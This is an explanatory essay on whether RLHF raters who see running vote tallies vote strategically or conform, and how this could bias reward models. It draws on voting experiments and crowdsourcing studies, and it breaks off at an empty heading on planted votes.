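# Do raters who see running vote tallies vote strategically, and does this bias reward models?

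## How rater judgements become a reward model, and what a tally could change

After its first round of training, a language model continues text in the style of the text it was trained on, including harmful material. To make it helpful, developers collect people's judgements of its outputs and use them to train it further, a method called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). The people who judge the outputs are called raters; some are paid and others volunteer. Developers use their judgements, known as preference data, to train a reward model, which takes a prompt and a response and returns a single score. They then use these scores to train the language model.

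RLHF is now one of several training stages, and AI models supply a good deal of the feedback. Lambert (2025) estimates in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* that one human preference judgement costs a dollar or more, while one from an AI model costs less than a cent. Human judgements are still used, and much of the industry treats them as a competitive advantage.

Several raters who judge the same output resemble voters. When a poll shows that a voter's favourite cannot win, the voter will often switch to a second choice who can. In *Modeling People's Voting Behavior with Poll Information*, Fairstein, Lauz and colleagues (2019) compared explanations of this behaviour using controlled experiments in which hundreds of people voted after seeing a non-binding poll. Their own model, which weighs a candidate's popularity in the poll against the voter's liking for that candidate, predicted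 the votes significantly better than other models from the literature. A rater who could see how earlier raters had judged an item would have the same sort of information. It is far less clear whether the rater would use it in the same way, and this depends partly on what happens to the rater's vote afterwards.

### One item, from prompt to policy

Coyne (2026), in *Three Models of RLHF Annotation*, divides RLHF into four steps. Raters rank outputs, and developers combine the rankings where several people judged the same output, train a reward model on the combined rankings, and use the reward model to tune the language model. HelpSteer3-Preference, a public dataset of about 40,000 items from the chipmaker NVIDIA, shows how each step works in practice.

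For *HelpSteer3-Preference*, Wang, Zeng and colleagues (2025) took prompts from records of real chatbot conversations and had two different language models answer each one. Three to five raters independently judged each pair of responses. Each rater chose a grade from −3 (the first response is much better) to +3 (the second is much better), excluding zero, and justified it in a sentence or two. Raters could instead mark both responses as invalid.

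Suppose five raters give one pair the grades −2, −2, −2, +1 and +2, so that three prefer the first response and two prefer the second. The NVIDIA team's aggregation rule turns these grades into one label by keeping the three that agree most closely, averaging them and rounding the result to a whole number. Here the three closest grades are all −2, so the label is −2, "first response better", and the two dissenting grades don't affect it. The team discards an item if its three closest grades lie more than two points apart. Items that average out at zero stay in the dataset but are not used to train the reward model.

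The team built its reward models on Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct, an open-weight language model from Meta, and then used them to train that same Llama model. The model being trained, called the policy, wrote responses, a reward model scored them, and each training step made high-scoring responses more likely. Through this process, raters' judgements can change a model's behaviour substantially. Training with one of the reward models raised the policy's score on Arena Hard, a test of 500 difficult user requests, from 62.4 to 87.0.

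### From a split vote to a score

Most reward models rest on the Bradley–Terry model, a formula that links the difference between two outputs' scores to the chance that a rater prefers one of them. Write r(A) and r(B) for the scores of responses A and B. Then:

P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + e^−[r(A) − r(B)])

Equal scores give a probability of one half. Lambert points out that adding the same constant to every score leaves all the probabilities unchanged, so only the gap between scores matters. The odds of A over B equal e raised to the gap, so the gap for any split is the natural logarithm of the odds. For a 60:40 split, the odds are 0.6/0.4 = 1.5 and the gap is ln 1.5, about 0.41.

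Training arrives at this number by minimising a total penalty. Each recorded comparison adds −ln P, where P is the probability the reward model gave to the rater's choice. If six raters in ten chose A, the total penalty for that item is smallest when the predicted probability of A is exactly 0.6. *The Representation-Rationalizability Tradeoff in Reward Learning* (2026) calls this target the pooled win probability, meaning the chance of preferring A averaged over all raters. It is not a measure of what people in general prefer. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) stresses that the score learned from pooled comparisons also depends on how developers sampled the comparisons, modelled the labels and chose the penalty.

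The last step can enlarge a small gap in reward. *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (Halpern, Micha and colleagues, 2026) gives the ideal solution for a policy that seeks reward while staying close to its starting point. In that solution, training multiplies the policy's original odds of producing A rather than B by e^(β × gap), where β sets how strongly training favours reward. The table uses β = 5, chosen only for illustration.

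| Raters choosing A, out of ten | Score gap | Multiplier on the odds of A over B |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0 | 1 |
| 6 | 0.41 | 7.6 |
| 7 | 0.85 | 69 |
| 8 | 1.39 | 1,024 |

If one rater in ten switches from B to A, taking the split from 60:40 to 70:30, the gap doubles and the final odds increase ninefold. Halpern and colleagues warn that errors which look minor in the reward model can grow in the policy. Real training is less sensitive to any single item, because one network scores every response and thousands of other comparisons affect the same parameters. A shift in the same direction across many items would be harder to dilute.

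All of this assumes that aggregation preserves the split in votes, and often it doesn't. Bachmann, Boehmer and colleagues (2026), in *AI of the People, by the People, for the People*, distinguish hard labels, which record only the winning answer, from soft labels, which keep the distribution of votes. According to Halpern and colleagues, many prominent systems reduce the votes to a majority label before training. Under that rule, 60:40 and 90:10 produce the same label, and an extra vote for the leader doesn't change it. Near an even split, though, a single pivotal vote can reverse the label. Coyne argues that the choice between hard and soft labels should depend on the raters' purpose, since a majority label can be defensible when they are establishing a fact, while a percentage suits an estimate of what a community thinks.

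### Pairs, best-of-several and scales

In the standard format, raters choose between two responses. They often also rate how strongly they prefer the winner, on a five- or eight-point scale, but Lambert notes that developers usually discard this rating and keep only which response won.

Other projects ask raters to pick the best of several responses. *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* (2025) introduced Community Alignment, a dataset for which 3,603 paid raters in five countries picked their favourite from sets of four responses. At least ten people judged responses to each of 2,582 prompts, which is unusual, since many datasets have one rater per prompt. Picking one response from four shows that it beat each of the other three, but leaves the order of those three unknown. A full ranking provides more information. For InstructGPT, an early RLHF model from OpenAI, raters ranked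 between four and nine responses to a prompt, and a ranking of nine gives 36 pairs.

In the third format, the rater scores one response at a time, typically from 1 to 5. Developers can turn these scores into pairs by matching the top-scoring response to a prompt with a lower-scoring one. *The History and Risks of Reinforcement Learning and Human Feedback* (2023) found that early projects used pair choices, group rankings or 1–5 scores, and often reduced the results to a winner and a loser before training.

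The rating format determines what a rater could learn from earlier votes. The rater would see two counts for a pair, four counts for a set of four, and an average for a scale. The format also limits how the rater could respond, since voting for a second choice instead of a favourite requires at least three options.

### Where a tally could enter

A running tally is the count or average of earlier raters' judgements on an item, shown to the next rater before that rater judges it. It can appear only after the first rater has submitted a judgement and before the aggregation rule closes the item. Later steps need not change, and the label used to train the reward model looks the same as any other. The alternative is blind rating, in which raters don't see each other's judgements. Raters for HelpSteer3-Preference were asked to judge independently, whereas some preference data come from online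 forums, where vote counts are typically public.

Some evidence suggests that the display matters. *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF* (2025) concluded that human feedback reflects both people's existing preferences and the interface used to collect it. Its experiments used sequential decision tasks and interventions designed to make people's answers fit a chosen formula, so they show that raters can be influenced but do not show how a tally would affect them. Lambert describes interface design for preference data as more art than science and says the effects of subtle changes are still poorly studied.

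A tally can also reduce how much information the votes contain, because a rater who has seen five earlier votes may partly repeat them. The Bradley–Terry loss treats each comparison as an independent observation, so the reward model is trained as if six such votes were as informative as six blind ones.

### Three reasons for the same vote

Suppose a rater, Dana, must pick the best of four responses to a user who asked whether to pay off a student loan early or invest the money. Response A urges investing, with a confidence Dana finds reckless. B is sound but dull. C asks about the interest rate before giving any advice, and Dana likes it best. D goes off topic. Dana sees that the tally shows five votes for B, four for A and none for C or D, and she votes for B rather than C.

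Dana may have done this to change the result. She still thinks C is the best response, but C is out of the running, A is one vote behind, and a vote for B helps keep A from winning. If that was her reason, her vote is strategic, meaning that it departs from her own view in order to get a collective result she likes better. It is also a compromise vote, because she has settled for a second choice that can win. A sincere vote, which reports what the rater prefers, would have gone to C. Kleine Buening, Gan and colleagues (2025) define the motive formally in *Strategyproof Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*. A strategic rater answers as if holding different preferences, so that the final policy comes out closer to the rater's real ones. (A training method is strategyproof if no rater can gain by doing this.) Their definition doesn't require a tally, since a rater with a good guess about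 the others' votes could vote strategically without seeing them, but a tally gives the rater the actual count.

Dana may instead have learned something from the other raters. She sees that nine people passed over C, so she reads it again and decides that it doesn't answer the user's question. She now believes B is better, so her vote is sincere, even though she would have voted differently without the tally.

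The remaining possibility is that she wanted to fit in. She still prefers C and does not much care which response wins, but she would rather not be the only one of ten to choose it. Psychologists have looked for conformity even among people who never meet. Macmillan's *12.6 Conformity*, a textbook chapter, cites studies of people deciding online after seeing the responses of anonymous, unseen others. Paid raters can also have a practical motive, which is to keep their work. Coyne lists agreement between raters among the usual checks on their work, and asks whether raters who give too many unexpected answers should be removed from the pool. Anyone worried about such a check has reason to follow the tally, whatever they think of the responses.

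The distinction between learning from others and fitting in goes back to Deutsch and Gerard's *A Study of Normative and Informational Social Influences upon Individual Judgment*, which criticised earlier researchers for carelessly grouping many different social factors together as "group" influence. Learning from others normally leads to a real change of opinion, which *Chapter 6. Influencing and Conforming*, from an open textbook, calls private acceptance. Fitting in serves the wish to belong and can leave the opinion unchanged. Both count as conformity, which covers any move towards the majority for a reason other than changing the result.

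In all three cases the dataset gains one vote for B. If Dana learned from the others, and C does dodge the question, her vote may be better than the one she would have cast without seeing the tally. If she voted strategically or to fit in, the reward model trains on a preference she does not hold.

### Three views and four questions

One view is that raters who see a running tally will vote strategically, as voters who see polls do, and abandon responses that look unable to win. Another is that raters will move towards the leader because they trust the majority or want to match it, without trying to influence the result. A third is that the effect is rare or harmless, since few raters see a tally and later training steps undo most of its effect.

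These views differ on four questions. Do the rating task's format and aggregation rule give a rater anything to gain from a strategic vote? Do raters care enough about what the model learns to want that gain? When votes shift after a tally appears, does the pattern fit strategy or conformity? How much of the shift remains once the reward model has trained on the labels?

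## The case that raters will vote strategically, as polled voters do

The conditions for a compromise vote are met when a rater picks the best of four responses, sees a running tally, and cares at least a little which response wins. Whether raters care depends on their attitude to the model they are helping to train. If they do, voting experiments suggest how they might vote. People in these experiments often abandon a favourite who is losing, even for very small sums and with little chance of changing the result. This evidence applies to raters only by analogy, since the participants were choosing between candidates or parties, not AI outputs.

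### A majority that loses by voting sincerely

In *An Experimental Study of Voting Rules and Polls in Three-Candidate Elections*, Forsythe, Rietz and colleagues (1996) designed elections in which sincere voting gives most voters the result they like least. They put students at the University of Iowa into groups of 14 and paid them according to which candidate won. Every member of a group saw the same payoff table and knew which row was their own.

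| Voters | Paid if Orange wins | Paid if Green wins | Paid if Blue wins |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 Orange supporters | $1.60 | $1.20 | $0.30 |
| 4 Green supporters | $1.20 | $1.60 | $0.30 |
| 6 Blue supporters | $0.60 | $0.60 | $1.90 |

Under plurality rule, each person has one vote and the candidate with the most votes wins. If all 14 voters vote sincerely, Blue wins with six votes and the other two candidates get four each. But eight of the voters like Blue least, and Blue would lose a two-way contest with either rival by eight votes to six.

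The eight could prevent this by uniting behind one candidate. An Orange supporter who votes for Green gives up the chance of $1.60 but may earn $1.20 instead of $0.30. One switch isn't enough, because it leaves Green with five votes against Blue's six. Three voters have to switch in the same direction to beat Blue outright, and if equal numbers of Orange and Green supporters switch, the changes cancel out. The majority voters therefore need a way to coordinate on one candidate, and a poll can provide it.

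The paper's model of this decision turns on near-ties, because a single vote matters only when two candidates are almost level at the top. The voter multiplies the perceived chance of each near-tie by the money at stake in it. Write p(OB) for the chance of a near-tie between Orange and Blue, and likewise for the other pairs. For an Orange supporter:

value of a vote for Orange = 1.30 × p(OB) + 0.40 × p(OG)

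value of a vote for Green = 0.90 × p(GB) − 0.40 × p(OG)

The numbers are differences between payoffs in the table, so 1.30 is $1.60 minus $0.30. When a poll puts Orange well behind, both near-ties involving Orange become less likely, and voting for Green becomes the better choice. If a near-tie between Orange and Green can be ignored, switching to Green makes sense once a Green–Blue near-tie seems about 1.4 times as likely as an Orange–Blue one, so a compromise vote can be reasonable even when Orange could still win.

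The students behaved much as this model predicts. In one set of 48 plurality elections, each group held a non-binding poll before it voted. Orange and Green polled differently in 44 of these, and whichever was ahead of the other won or tied for first in 41 of the 44 elections. In the other four polls, Orange and Green tied with each other, so the majority got no signal. Blue won three of those elections and tied for first in the fourth.

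The comparison with elections that had no polls is less clear-cut. Counting ties as fractions of a win, Blue won 20% of the elections with polls and 26% of those without, but with so few sessions the difference was not statistically significant. The same team had found a significant fall in an earlier experiment with this design. The groups without polls still had information about how others voted, because each group voted eight times and saw every result. In three of the six groups, these results served the same purpose as a poll, and whichever of Orange or Green got ahead in an early round won all the later ones.

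Polls affected the result much less under other voting rules. When Forsythe and colleagues used the Borda count, which here gave two points to a voter's first choice and one to the second, the poll leader won or tied in only 18 of 42 elections. Under approval voting, where people can vote for as many candidates as they like, the poll leader won outright in 23 of 43. The case for expecting raters to rally behind a viable option is therefore strongest when each rater picks one response and the response with the most votes wins.

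### Adding information about the other voters

A candidate like Blue makes the need to join forces obvious. Tyszler and Schram (2015), in *Information and strategic voting*, used no such candidate and varied how much voters knew about each other's preferences. They placed 288 students in Amsterdam into electorates of 12, each of which voted 40 times by plurality rule. Before each election, they randomly assigned every student one of three preference orders (ABC, BCA or CAB). A student earned 10 points if their favourite won and 1 point if their last choice won. The second choice was worth 8 points in some electorates and 3 in others. Half of the electorates learned before each vote how many of the 12 held each order.

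| Value of second choice | Votes for second choice, no information | Votes for second choice, with information |
|---|---|---|
| 3 points | 5% | 17% |
| 8 points | 19% | 25% |

When the second choice was worth little, information more than tripled the rate at which students voted for it. When it was worth almost as much as the favourite, many students already voted for it without information, and the rise from 19% to 25% with information was not statistically significant.

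The students who switched were mostly those with a strategic reason to do so. Students whose favourite had the most support almost never switched, while those whose favourite had the least support voted for their second choice more often than their first. Other things equal, students whose favourite was in last place were 54 to 57 percentage points more likely to switch than those whose favourite was in the lead.

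One result fits this case less well. Tyszler and Schram counted every vote for a second choice as strategic, whatever the reason for it, and some of these votes could achieve little. Suppose five voters favour A, four favour B and three favour C. If the C supporters' second choice is A, their switching would achieve little, because A is likely to win anyway. Suppose instead that three favour B and four favour C, and that the B supporters like A least. By switching to C, they can outvote A by seven to five. When the second choice was worth only 3 points, the researchers' model predicted more switching among voters who liked the front-runner least, but these students switched only 29% of the time, compared with 44% for those whose second choice was the front-runner.

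This switching made the winner more predictable. The option with the most sincere support won 93–96% of elections when students had information and 72–88% when they didn't. If raters behaved the same way, a label that recorded only the winning response would often be the same as under sincere voting, but the vote shares would be too lopsided.

### Crowd workers with a poll in front of them

For *A Study of Human Behavior in Online Voting*, Tal, Meir and Gal (2015) recruited workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid tasks. These workers are closer to the people who rate AI outputs for pay than students playing 40 rounds for money in a laboratory are. They passed a quiz on the rules, then spent two or three minutes voting. The study covered more than 300 people and 2,500 rounds across two games.

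In the poll game, 134 workers played 2,379 rounds. In each round, the worker saw three coloured candidates, arranged from most to least preferred. A bar showed each candidate's votes in a poll, and the leader's bar had a glow around it. The worker voted once, then software drew all the other votes at random in proportion to the poll results and announced the winner. It paid the worker 10 cents if the favourite won, 5 cents for the second choice and nothing for the third. The simulated electorate had 103, 1,009 or 10,007 voters.

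Tal and colleagues set aside the few workers who seemed to click at random and those who always voted for their favourite. They studied the rest, who were the large majority. Their detailed figures come from the electorate of 1,009. When the favourite was last in the poll, 64% of votes went to the second choice if it was the runner-up and 73% if it was leading. The favourite kept 92% of votes when it was leading but only 70% when it was second. Many of the remaining 30% went to a leader the voter liked less.

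The stakes in these rounds were tiny. Tal and colleagues give the example of a poll with 46, 31 and 26 votes, where they put the chance of a tie between the top two at about 0.9% and between the leader and the third candidate at about 0.15%. A tie pays the average of the two prizes. For a worker whose favourite is third and whose second choice is the runner-up, breaking a tie in favour of the second choice gains 2.5 cents, which at 0.9% is worth about 0.02 cents. Breaking a tie in favour of the favourite gains 5 cents, but at 0.15% that is worth less than 0.01 cents. Voting for the second choice is therefore better, but only by slightly more than 0.01 cents.

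A vote is more likely to be pivotal (to change the result) when the poll is closer. In one poll that the paper illustrates, with 38, 35 and 30 votes, the chance of a tie between the top two is roughly 4% under the same sampling rule, which still makes a vote worth only a fraction of a cent. The chance of being pivotal is even smaller in the larger electorates, and the researchers treat it as negligible. Yet workers voted in much the same way whether the electorate had 103 members or 10,007.

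This is the most encouraging finding in the literature for anyone who expects raters to vote strategically. The crowd workers compromised in most of the relevant rounds even though their votes hardly mattered, so raters might do the same when one vote on one item makes little difference. But people who pay so little attention to the odds are probably not calculating. They seem to be following a rule of thumb, and that rule may not be aimed at changing results.

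### Compromise or leader bias?

A larger dataset from the same game allows us to separate two habits. In *Predicting Strategic Voting Behavior with Poll Information*, Fairstein, Lauz and colleagues (2018) analysed the votes of 595 people, including those who voted erratically or always sincerely. The table shows each candidate's share of the votes, calculated from the paper's counts, in the four situations where the favourite was not leading.

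| Order of candidates in the poll | Voted for favourite | Voted for second choice | Voted for least-liked |
|---|---|---|---|
| Second choice, least-liked, favourite | 33% | 65% | 2% |
| Least-liked, second choice, favourite | 36% | 45% | 19% |
| Second choice, favourite, least-liked | 55% | 44% | 1% |
| Least-liked, favourite, second choice | 76% | 9% | 15% |

Voting for the second choice could raise a participant's expected pay only in the top two rows, where the favourite was last. In the first row, the second choice was also the leader, so both strategy and conformity could explain a vote for the second choice. The second row is a cleaner test because the leader was the candidate the voter liked least. Conformity gives no obvious reason to vote for the second choice there, yet that candidate received 45% of the votes, more than any other.

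The third row is harder to explain as strategy. The voter's favourite was in second place and could still win, yet 44% of votes went to the leader, who was only the voter's second choice. Tal and colleagues point out that voting this way lowers expected pay. They use "herding" for the tendency to vote for the leader more often than the payoffs justify, which later papers call "leader bias". The tendency was weaker but still present when the leader was the candidate that paid the voter nothing. Some of those votes came from people clicking at random, but in the fourth row the least-liked candidate still got more votes when leading than the second choice got when in last place.

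Leader bias surprised the researchers. The usual explanation for following a crowd is that people are unsure how good the options are, but these participants knew exactly what each candidate was worth to them. Tal and colleagues suggest that voting for the leader may be a kind of default that takes no effort, like voting for one's favourite.

Compromise and leader bias mostly occur in the same people. Fairstein and colleagues found that 10–15% of participants always voted sincerely. About 40% often compromised when their favourite was last and otherwise voted sincerely, and about 50% did that and also tended to vote for their second choice when it was leading. The journal version of the results, *Strategic voting in the lab* (2020), also reports both compromise and leader bias in its largest group. If raters behave like these crowd workers, many would compromise, and many of those would also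 favour the leading response when they had no strategic reason to.

### How popularity can stand in for probability

Fairstein and colleagues then tested how such voters decide, with 520 new crowd workers and more than 14,000 votes. Models in which people reason only about possible ties, with no allowance for leader bias, predicted the votes far worse than the team's own model, which considers how popular each candidate is and how much the voter likes it, but not ties.

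In that model the voter gives each candidate a score and votes for the highest. Leaving out a small constant that deals with payoffs of zero, the score is:

score = (liking)^α × (attainability)^(2 − α)

Attainability is a number between 0 and 1 that rises with the candidate's share of the poll. The weight α differs from person to person. A person with α = 2 ignores attainability and always votes sincerely, while a person with α = 0 ignores liking and always votes for the leader.

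To apply the model to a running tally, suppose Dana is choosing between four responses, with five votes for B, four for A and none for C or D. Her liking is 10 for C, 6 for B, 2 for A and 0 for D. If attainability responds moderately sharply to vote share (β = 5 in the paper's formula), it is 0.82 for B, 0.75 for A and 0.21 for C. At α = 1 the score is liking times attainability, which gives 4.9 for B, 2.1 for C and 1.5 for A, so Dana votes for B. She would stay with C only if her α were above about 1.45. The likings and settings are invented, and nobody has fitted this model to raters, but the example shows why a person could make a compromise vote without asking whether it will be pivotal.

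Participants described a wide range of strategies. One tried to vote for whoever was most likely to beat the candidate that paid nothing, which is textbook strategic voting. Another mostly voted for the leader and considered the payoffs only when the race was close. Participants often didn't follow the strategies they described, and some who said they would never vote for their least-liked candidate voted for that candidate anyway.

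The 2018 analysis gives a reason for caution in predicting strategic voting on rating panels, which are usually small. The fitted values of α were much higher in polls with fewer than ten voters than in large ones, so people in the small polls gave more weight to their own preferences and less to popularity. Fairstein and colleagues suggest this may be because a voter in a small group has a real chance of deciding the result.

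### Live counts in small groups

Tal and colleagues' second game looks more like a rating panel with a running tally. Groups of three, five or seven crowd workers chose among three candidates. The game began by showing everyone's sincere vote, and members then took turns keeping or changing their votes. At every step they could see how many votes each candidate had and who had cast them, but not what the others really preferred. The game stopped once everyone had kept the same vote for two full rounds, or after a number of rounds that the players didn't know in advance.

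The researchers checked whether, on each turn, the player could immediately improve the result by changing their vote. Players made the change about 60% of the time when it would help, and kept their votes more than 90% of the time when no change would help. These figures are for groups of five, again excluding the random and always-sincere players, but groups of three and seven showed the same patterns. Supporters of the initial leader and of its rivals behaved alike once the researchers accounted for whether a player was pivotal at that moment.

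This is better evidence of strategy than anything in the poll game, because people's behaviour changed with their power to affect the result. A voter who sees a poll has to guess at that power, but a rater who sees the votes already cast can sometimes know it. If four of five raters have voted and two responses have two votes each, the fifth rater can see that a vote for either one will break the tie and a vote for any other response will not.

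There are two reasons for caution. Almost a third of all compromise moves came when the player would have done better to keep their current vote, so even here some moves had a cause other than strategy. Players could also take a vote back later, so experimenting carried little risk. A rater normally votes once, and an early rater who sees only one or two votes knows very little about what the final tally will be.

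### When the count is misleading

Strategic voters need an idea of who can win, and they take it from the figures they see. In *Can biased polls distort electoral results?*, Boukouras, Jennings and colleagues (2023) examined what happens when voters see a slanted selection of polls. The 375 participants, at British universities, voted in groups of 15 for one of two candidates, K and J. Before each election the software took five polls of four voters each, and some groups saw only the two most favourable to K.

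K's average vote share was 16 percentage points higher in those groups than in groups that saw all five polls, and 8.6 points higher than in groups that saw two polls picked at random. In a third experiment, the researchers told participants exactly how the polls had been selected, and K still gained 6.1 points. Participants in that experiment discounted the polls a little. The polls they saw gave K an average of 74.5%, and they expected K to get 68.7%, but the true figure under full disclosure was nearer 60%.

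These results don't show strategic voting. With two candidates there is no compromise candidate to switch to, and many voters lacked information about the candidates' quality, so following the polls was partly a way of learning from better-informed people. But the results also show that displayed figures shape expectations even when people know the figures are skewed, and this carries over to strategic voting. A running tally after three votes is also a small sample, though nobody has selected it on purpose. If later raters use it to judge which responses can win, who happened to rate first could determine which responses they treat as contenders.

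### Why real elections show lower rates

Strategic voting is much less common outside the laboratory. Meffert and Gschwend (2011), in *Polls, coalition signals and strategic voting*, reviewed studies from a range of democracies and put the usual share of strategic voters at 5–15% of the electorate. A forecast for raters that starts from this range would be much lower than one that starts from the crowd workers' 64–73%.

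The figures differ partly because they cover different groups of voters. The high figures are rates among people whose favourite was last in the poll, excluding those who always voted sincerely. The low figures are shares of everyone who voted, including the many whose favourite was doing well. If one voter in five supports a candidate with no hope and 65% of those voters compromise, 13% of the electorate votes strategically, which is well within the range for real elections. Tyszler and Schram's figures of 17% and 25% for informed voters also cover everyone, and they are not far above that range. If raters behave similarly, a rater whose favourite response is losing badly might be quite likely to compromise, but the share of strategic votes across a whole dataset would stay modest because most raters would not be in that position.

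Meffert and Gschwend ran an experiment during two German state election campaigns in 2006, using real parties and the participants' real political preferences. They altered only the polls and the parties' statements about possible coalitions. The participants were students, who each received €7 whatever the outcome. Among the 200 who were eligible to vote in German elections, the theory of strategic voting held for only a small number, and other factors explained most of the votes for a party other than the voter's favourite. Meffert and Gschwend conclude that it is misleading to treat every such vote as strategic.

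Like raters, but unlike players in the games with coloured candidates, participants in this experiment had their own preferences and received fixed pay. However, loyalty to a political party is probably stronger than a preference for one chatbot answer over another, which would make voters more reluctant than raters to compromise. Even so, the strategic view does worst in the experiment that most resembles rating in preferences and pay, which should lower the forecast.

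### Conditions the experiments share

Most of the experiments that found high rates of strategic voting assigned people their preferences. A participant saw on the screen that Orange was worth $1.60 and Green $1.20, and no poll could change those values. Researchers could therefore be confident that a vote for the second choice was a compromise and not a change in preference. A rater has to form a preference by reading the responses, perhaps with the tally already in view, so a switch to the leading response could be a sincere change of mind.

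They also paid participants small sums, which were higher when a candidate the participant liked won. A rater who receives a fixed fee per judgement has no such incentive, so any motive to vote strategically would have to come from caring about what the model learns.

The strategic votes all came from elections with at least three options. Endersby and Shaw (2009), in *Strategic Voting in Plurality Elections*, ran simulated campaigns in which participants saw two opinion polls before they voted. Participants voted sincerely between two alternatives but tactically among three or more, where they soon narrowed the field to two. The standard format for preference data has only two responses, so raters can't compromise on a second choice to keep out a third.

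Finally, each election had one winner, and in most of the experiments the participants learned who it was straight after voting. That kept the problem simple, which seems to matter. *Strategic, sincere, and heuristic voting under four election rules* (Van der Straeten et al., 2010) found that people voted strategically when the calculation was easy. In two-round elections, where it was harder, they used rules of thumb, and under the single transferable vote, a system of ranked ballots, they voted sincerely. A rater can easily see which response is ahead, but it is far harder to work out how one more vote for it would affect a model trained on thousands of other comparisons. Raters also see no result at the end of the item that could help them learn.

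## The case that raters follow the tally rather than game it

In the standard rating task, raters choose between two responses for a flat fee, which gives them little reason to vote strategically. Yet people in similar tasks still change their answers when they can see earlier votes. Conformity would explain this. Raters might follow the count because they trust it, because they want to fit in, or simply because it saves effort.

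### Relevance judgements with earlier votes on display

Researchers who test search engines often pay crowd workers to judge which documents are relevant to which topics. *Cognitive Biases in Crowdsourcing* (Eickhoff, 2018), the closest study to the question, examined several features of this task that might distort the judgements, including a display of other workers' answers.

Workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk read a short topic description and a document, then marked the document as relevant or not relevant. The documents were web pages, news stories and medical articles. Experts at the US National Institute of Standards and Technology had already judged them, so Eickhoff could check each worker's label against an expert's. Workers who saw no tally matched the experts about 80% of the time. In the tally version, the screen also showed how many earlier workers had chosen each answer.

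Eickhoff first showed workers invented tallies for 300 pairs of topics and documents, half of them relevant. Each tally gave the number of earlier users, out of 10, who had supposedly judged the document relevant. The chance that a worker would choose "relevant" rose steadily with the tally, whether or not the document was relevant. Low tallies biased workers towards "not relevant" slightly less than high tallies biased them towards "relevant". Tallies of 4, 5 or 6 caused little bias.

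Next, workers saw the true counts, and accuracy fell from 80% to 76%. Eickhoff attributes the drop to early mistakes that later workers repeated. For the same documents, agreement with the majority rose only gradually as votes accumulated when the votes were hidden, but sharply when workers could see them.

Copying is probably not the whole explanation. Copying one earlier worker at random should leave average accuracy at 80%, and copying the majority should usually raise it, because most earlier votes are correct. *Social Influence Undermines the Wisdom of the Crowd in Sequential Decision Making* (Frey and van de Rijt, 2020) reports such a rise among people who answered two-option quiz questions one after another. According to the European University Institute's *When the wisdom of the crowd turns negative*, people who could see earlier answers were more accurate on average, but the majority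 was wrong more often. In eight laboratory sessions, using questions that most people got right on their own, majorities were correct 179 times out of 200 when people answered blind and 160 times when they saw earlier answers. Eickhoff's workers, by contrast, became less accurate as individuals, which suggests that some also read less carefully once they had a count to rely on.

Eickhoff found a bigger loss in a larger comparison. Three workers labeled each of 4,500 topic-document pairs, at 3 cents a label. Accuracy was 0.79 when workers labeled blind and 0.69 when they saw true tallies. The loss ranged from 0.01 to 0.22 across the nine sets of topics and was statistically significant in six. If the tallies covered only the three workers assigned to each pair, nobody saw more than two earlier votes, so a loss of 0.10 is surprisingly large.

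Some of that loss in accuracy may have little to do with seeing other people's votes. In the same comparison, Eickhoff gave workers irrelevant details about each document, such as its age, and marked some of those details "unknown". Accuracy fell to 0.70, almost as far as it did with the tallies. It fell further, to 0.63, when workers had to guess a document's relevance from such details before they could read it. Workers paid 3 cents a label may be easily distracted by anything extra on the screen, including a tally.

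### Search rankers trained on the labels

Eickhoff also tested whether the errors would carry over to a system that learned from the labels. A search ranker scores documents for a query and sorts them by score, much as a reward model scores responses to a prompt. Eickhoff trained two types of ranker, one based on decision trees (LambdaMART) and one a neural network (DRMM), and compared their rankings with the experts' judgements on topics not used in training. The scores below run from 0 to 1 and are higher when relevant documents appear near the top.

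| Documents | Ranker | Blind labels | Labels with tallies shown | Expert labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Web pages | LambdaMART | 0.28 | 0.25 | 0.34 |
| Web pages | DRMM | 0.30 | 0.20 | 0.32 |
| Medical articles | LambdaMART | 0.24 | 0.23 | 0.32 |
| Medical articles | DRMM | 0.21 | 0.15 | 0.24 |
| News stories | LambdaMART | 0.32 | 0.28 | 0.38 |
| News stories | DRMM | 0.28 | 0.23 | 0.32 |

Rankers trained on the tally labels did worse in all six comparisons, and five of the losses were statistically significant. The exception was LambdaMART on medical articles, whose score fell only from 0.24 to 0.23. This may be partly because the tallies had barely affected label accuracy in two of the three sets of medical topics. But DRMM lost more than a quarter of its score on the same medical labels, so the damage also depends on the ranker. For all three types of document, DRMM trained on tally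 labels did worse than BM25, a standard word-matching formula that needs no training labels.

Tallies also made the labels less useful for comparing search engines. Eickhoff used each set of labels to rank past entries in search competitions, then compared each ranking with the one based on expert judgements. The correlation ranged from 0.74 to 0.93 for blind labels and from 0.65 to 0.83 for labels collected with tallies. A developer who used tally-influenced ratings to choose between two language models could face the same problem.

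We can't infer from these results how large the loss would be for a reward model, because reward models start from a language model already trained on a great deal of text, and they learn preferences, which often have no expert answer. The results show that a system trained on tally-influenced labels can perform worse, even when workers had nothing to gain by manipulating the result.

### Why a strategic worker would ignore the tally

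Suppose three workers label a document by majority vote, and the third worker thinks the document is relevant. If the first two agree, the third vote can't change the label. If they disagree, the third vote decides it, and voting "relevant" produces the label the worker wants. Voting "not relevant" never helps. The same is true with more workers, or if the label is the share of votes rather than the majority's choice. A worker who understands the rule and wants the right label should therefore vote sincerely, whatever the tally shows.

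The workers had little reason to care about the label. They earned 3 cents whichever side won, and probably few had a personal interest in whether an old news story matched someone else's search topic.

The pattern of votes also seems inconsistent with strategic voting. Eickhoff's invented tallies had the most influence when they were lopsided, which is when one more vote matters least. They had almost none between 4 and 6, when a vote is most likely to decide the result. In Tal and colleagues' small-group game with live counts, by contrast, crowd workers' choices depended on whether they could change the result.

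An experiment on pay supports the same reading. In an online version of their quiz, Frey and van de Rijt paid people in some groups only for their own correct answers, and people in other groups for the group's result as well. When pay also depended on the group's result, a person's odds of choosing the correct answer were about 12 times higher if everyone before them had chosen it than if nobody had. When pay depended only on their own answers, the odds were about 5 times higher. People paid only for their own answers had no financial reason to influence the group's result, but they still followed earlier answers.

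Studies disagree on whether individual pay makes people follow others more or less. *Self serving incentives impair collective decisions by increasing conformity* (2019) found the opposite of Frey and van de Rijt. People moved towards the group's average when they were paid for their own accuracy, and their answers became more varied when they were paid for the group's performance. Rating projects that check the quality of each person's work resemble the individual scheme, so on this evidence their raters may be especially likely to follow a tally.

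### Planted votes on a discussion site

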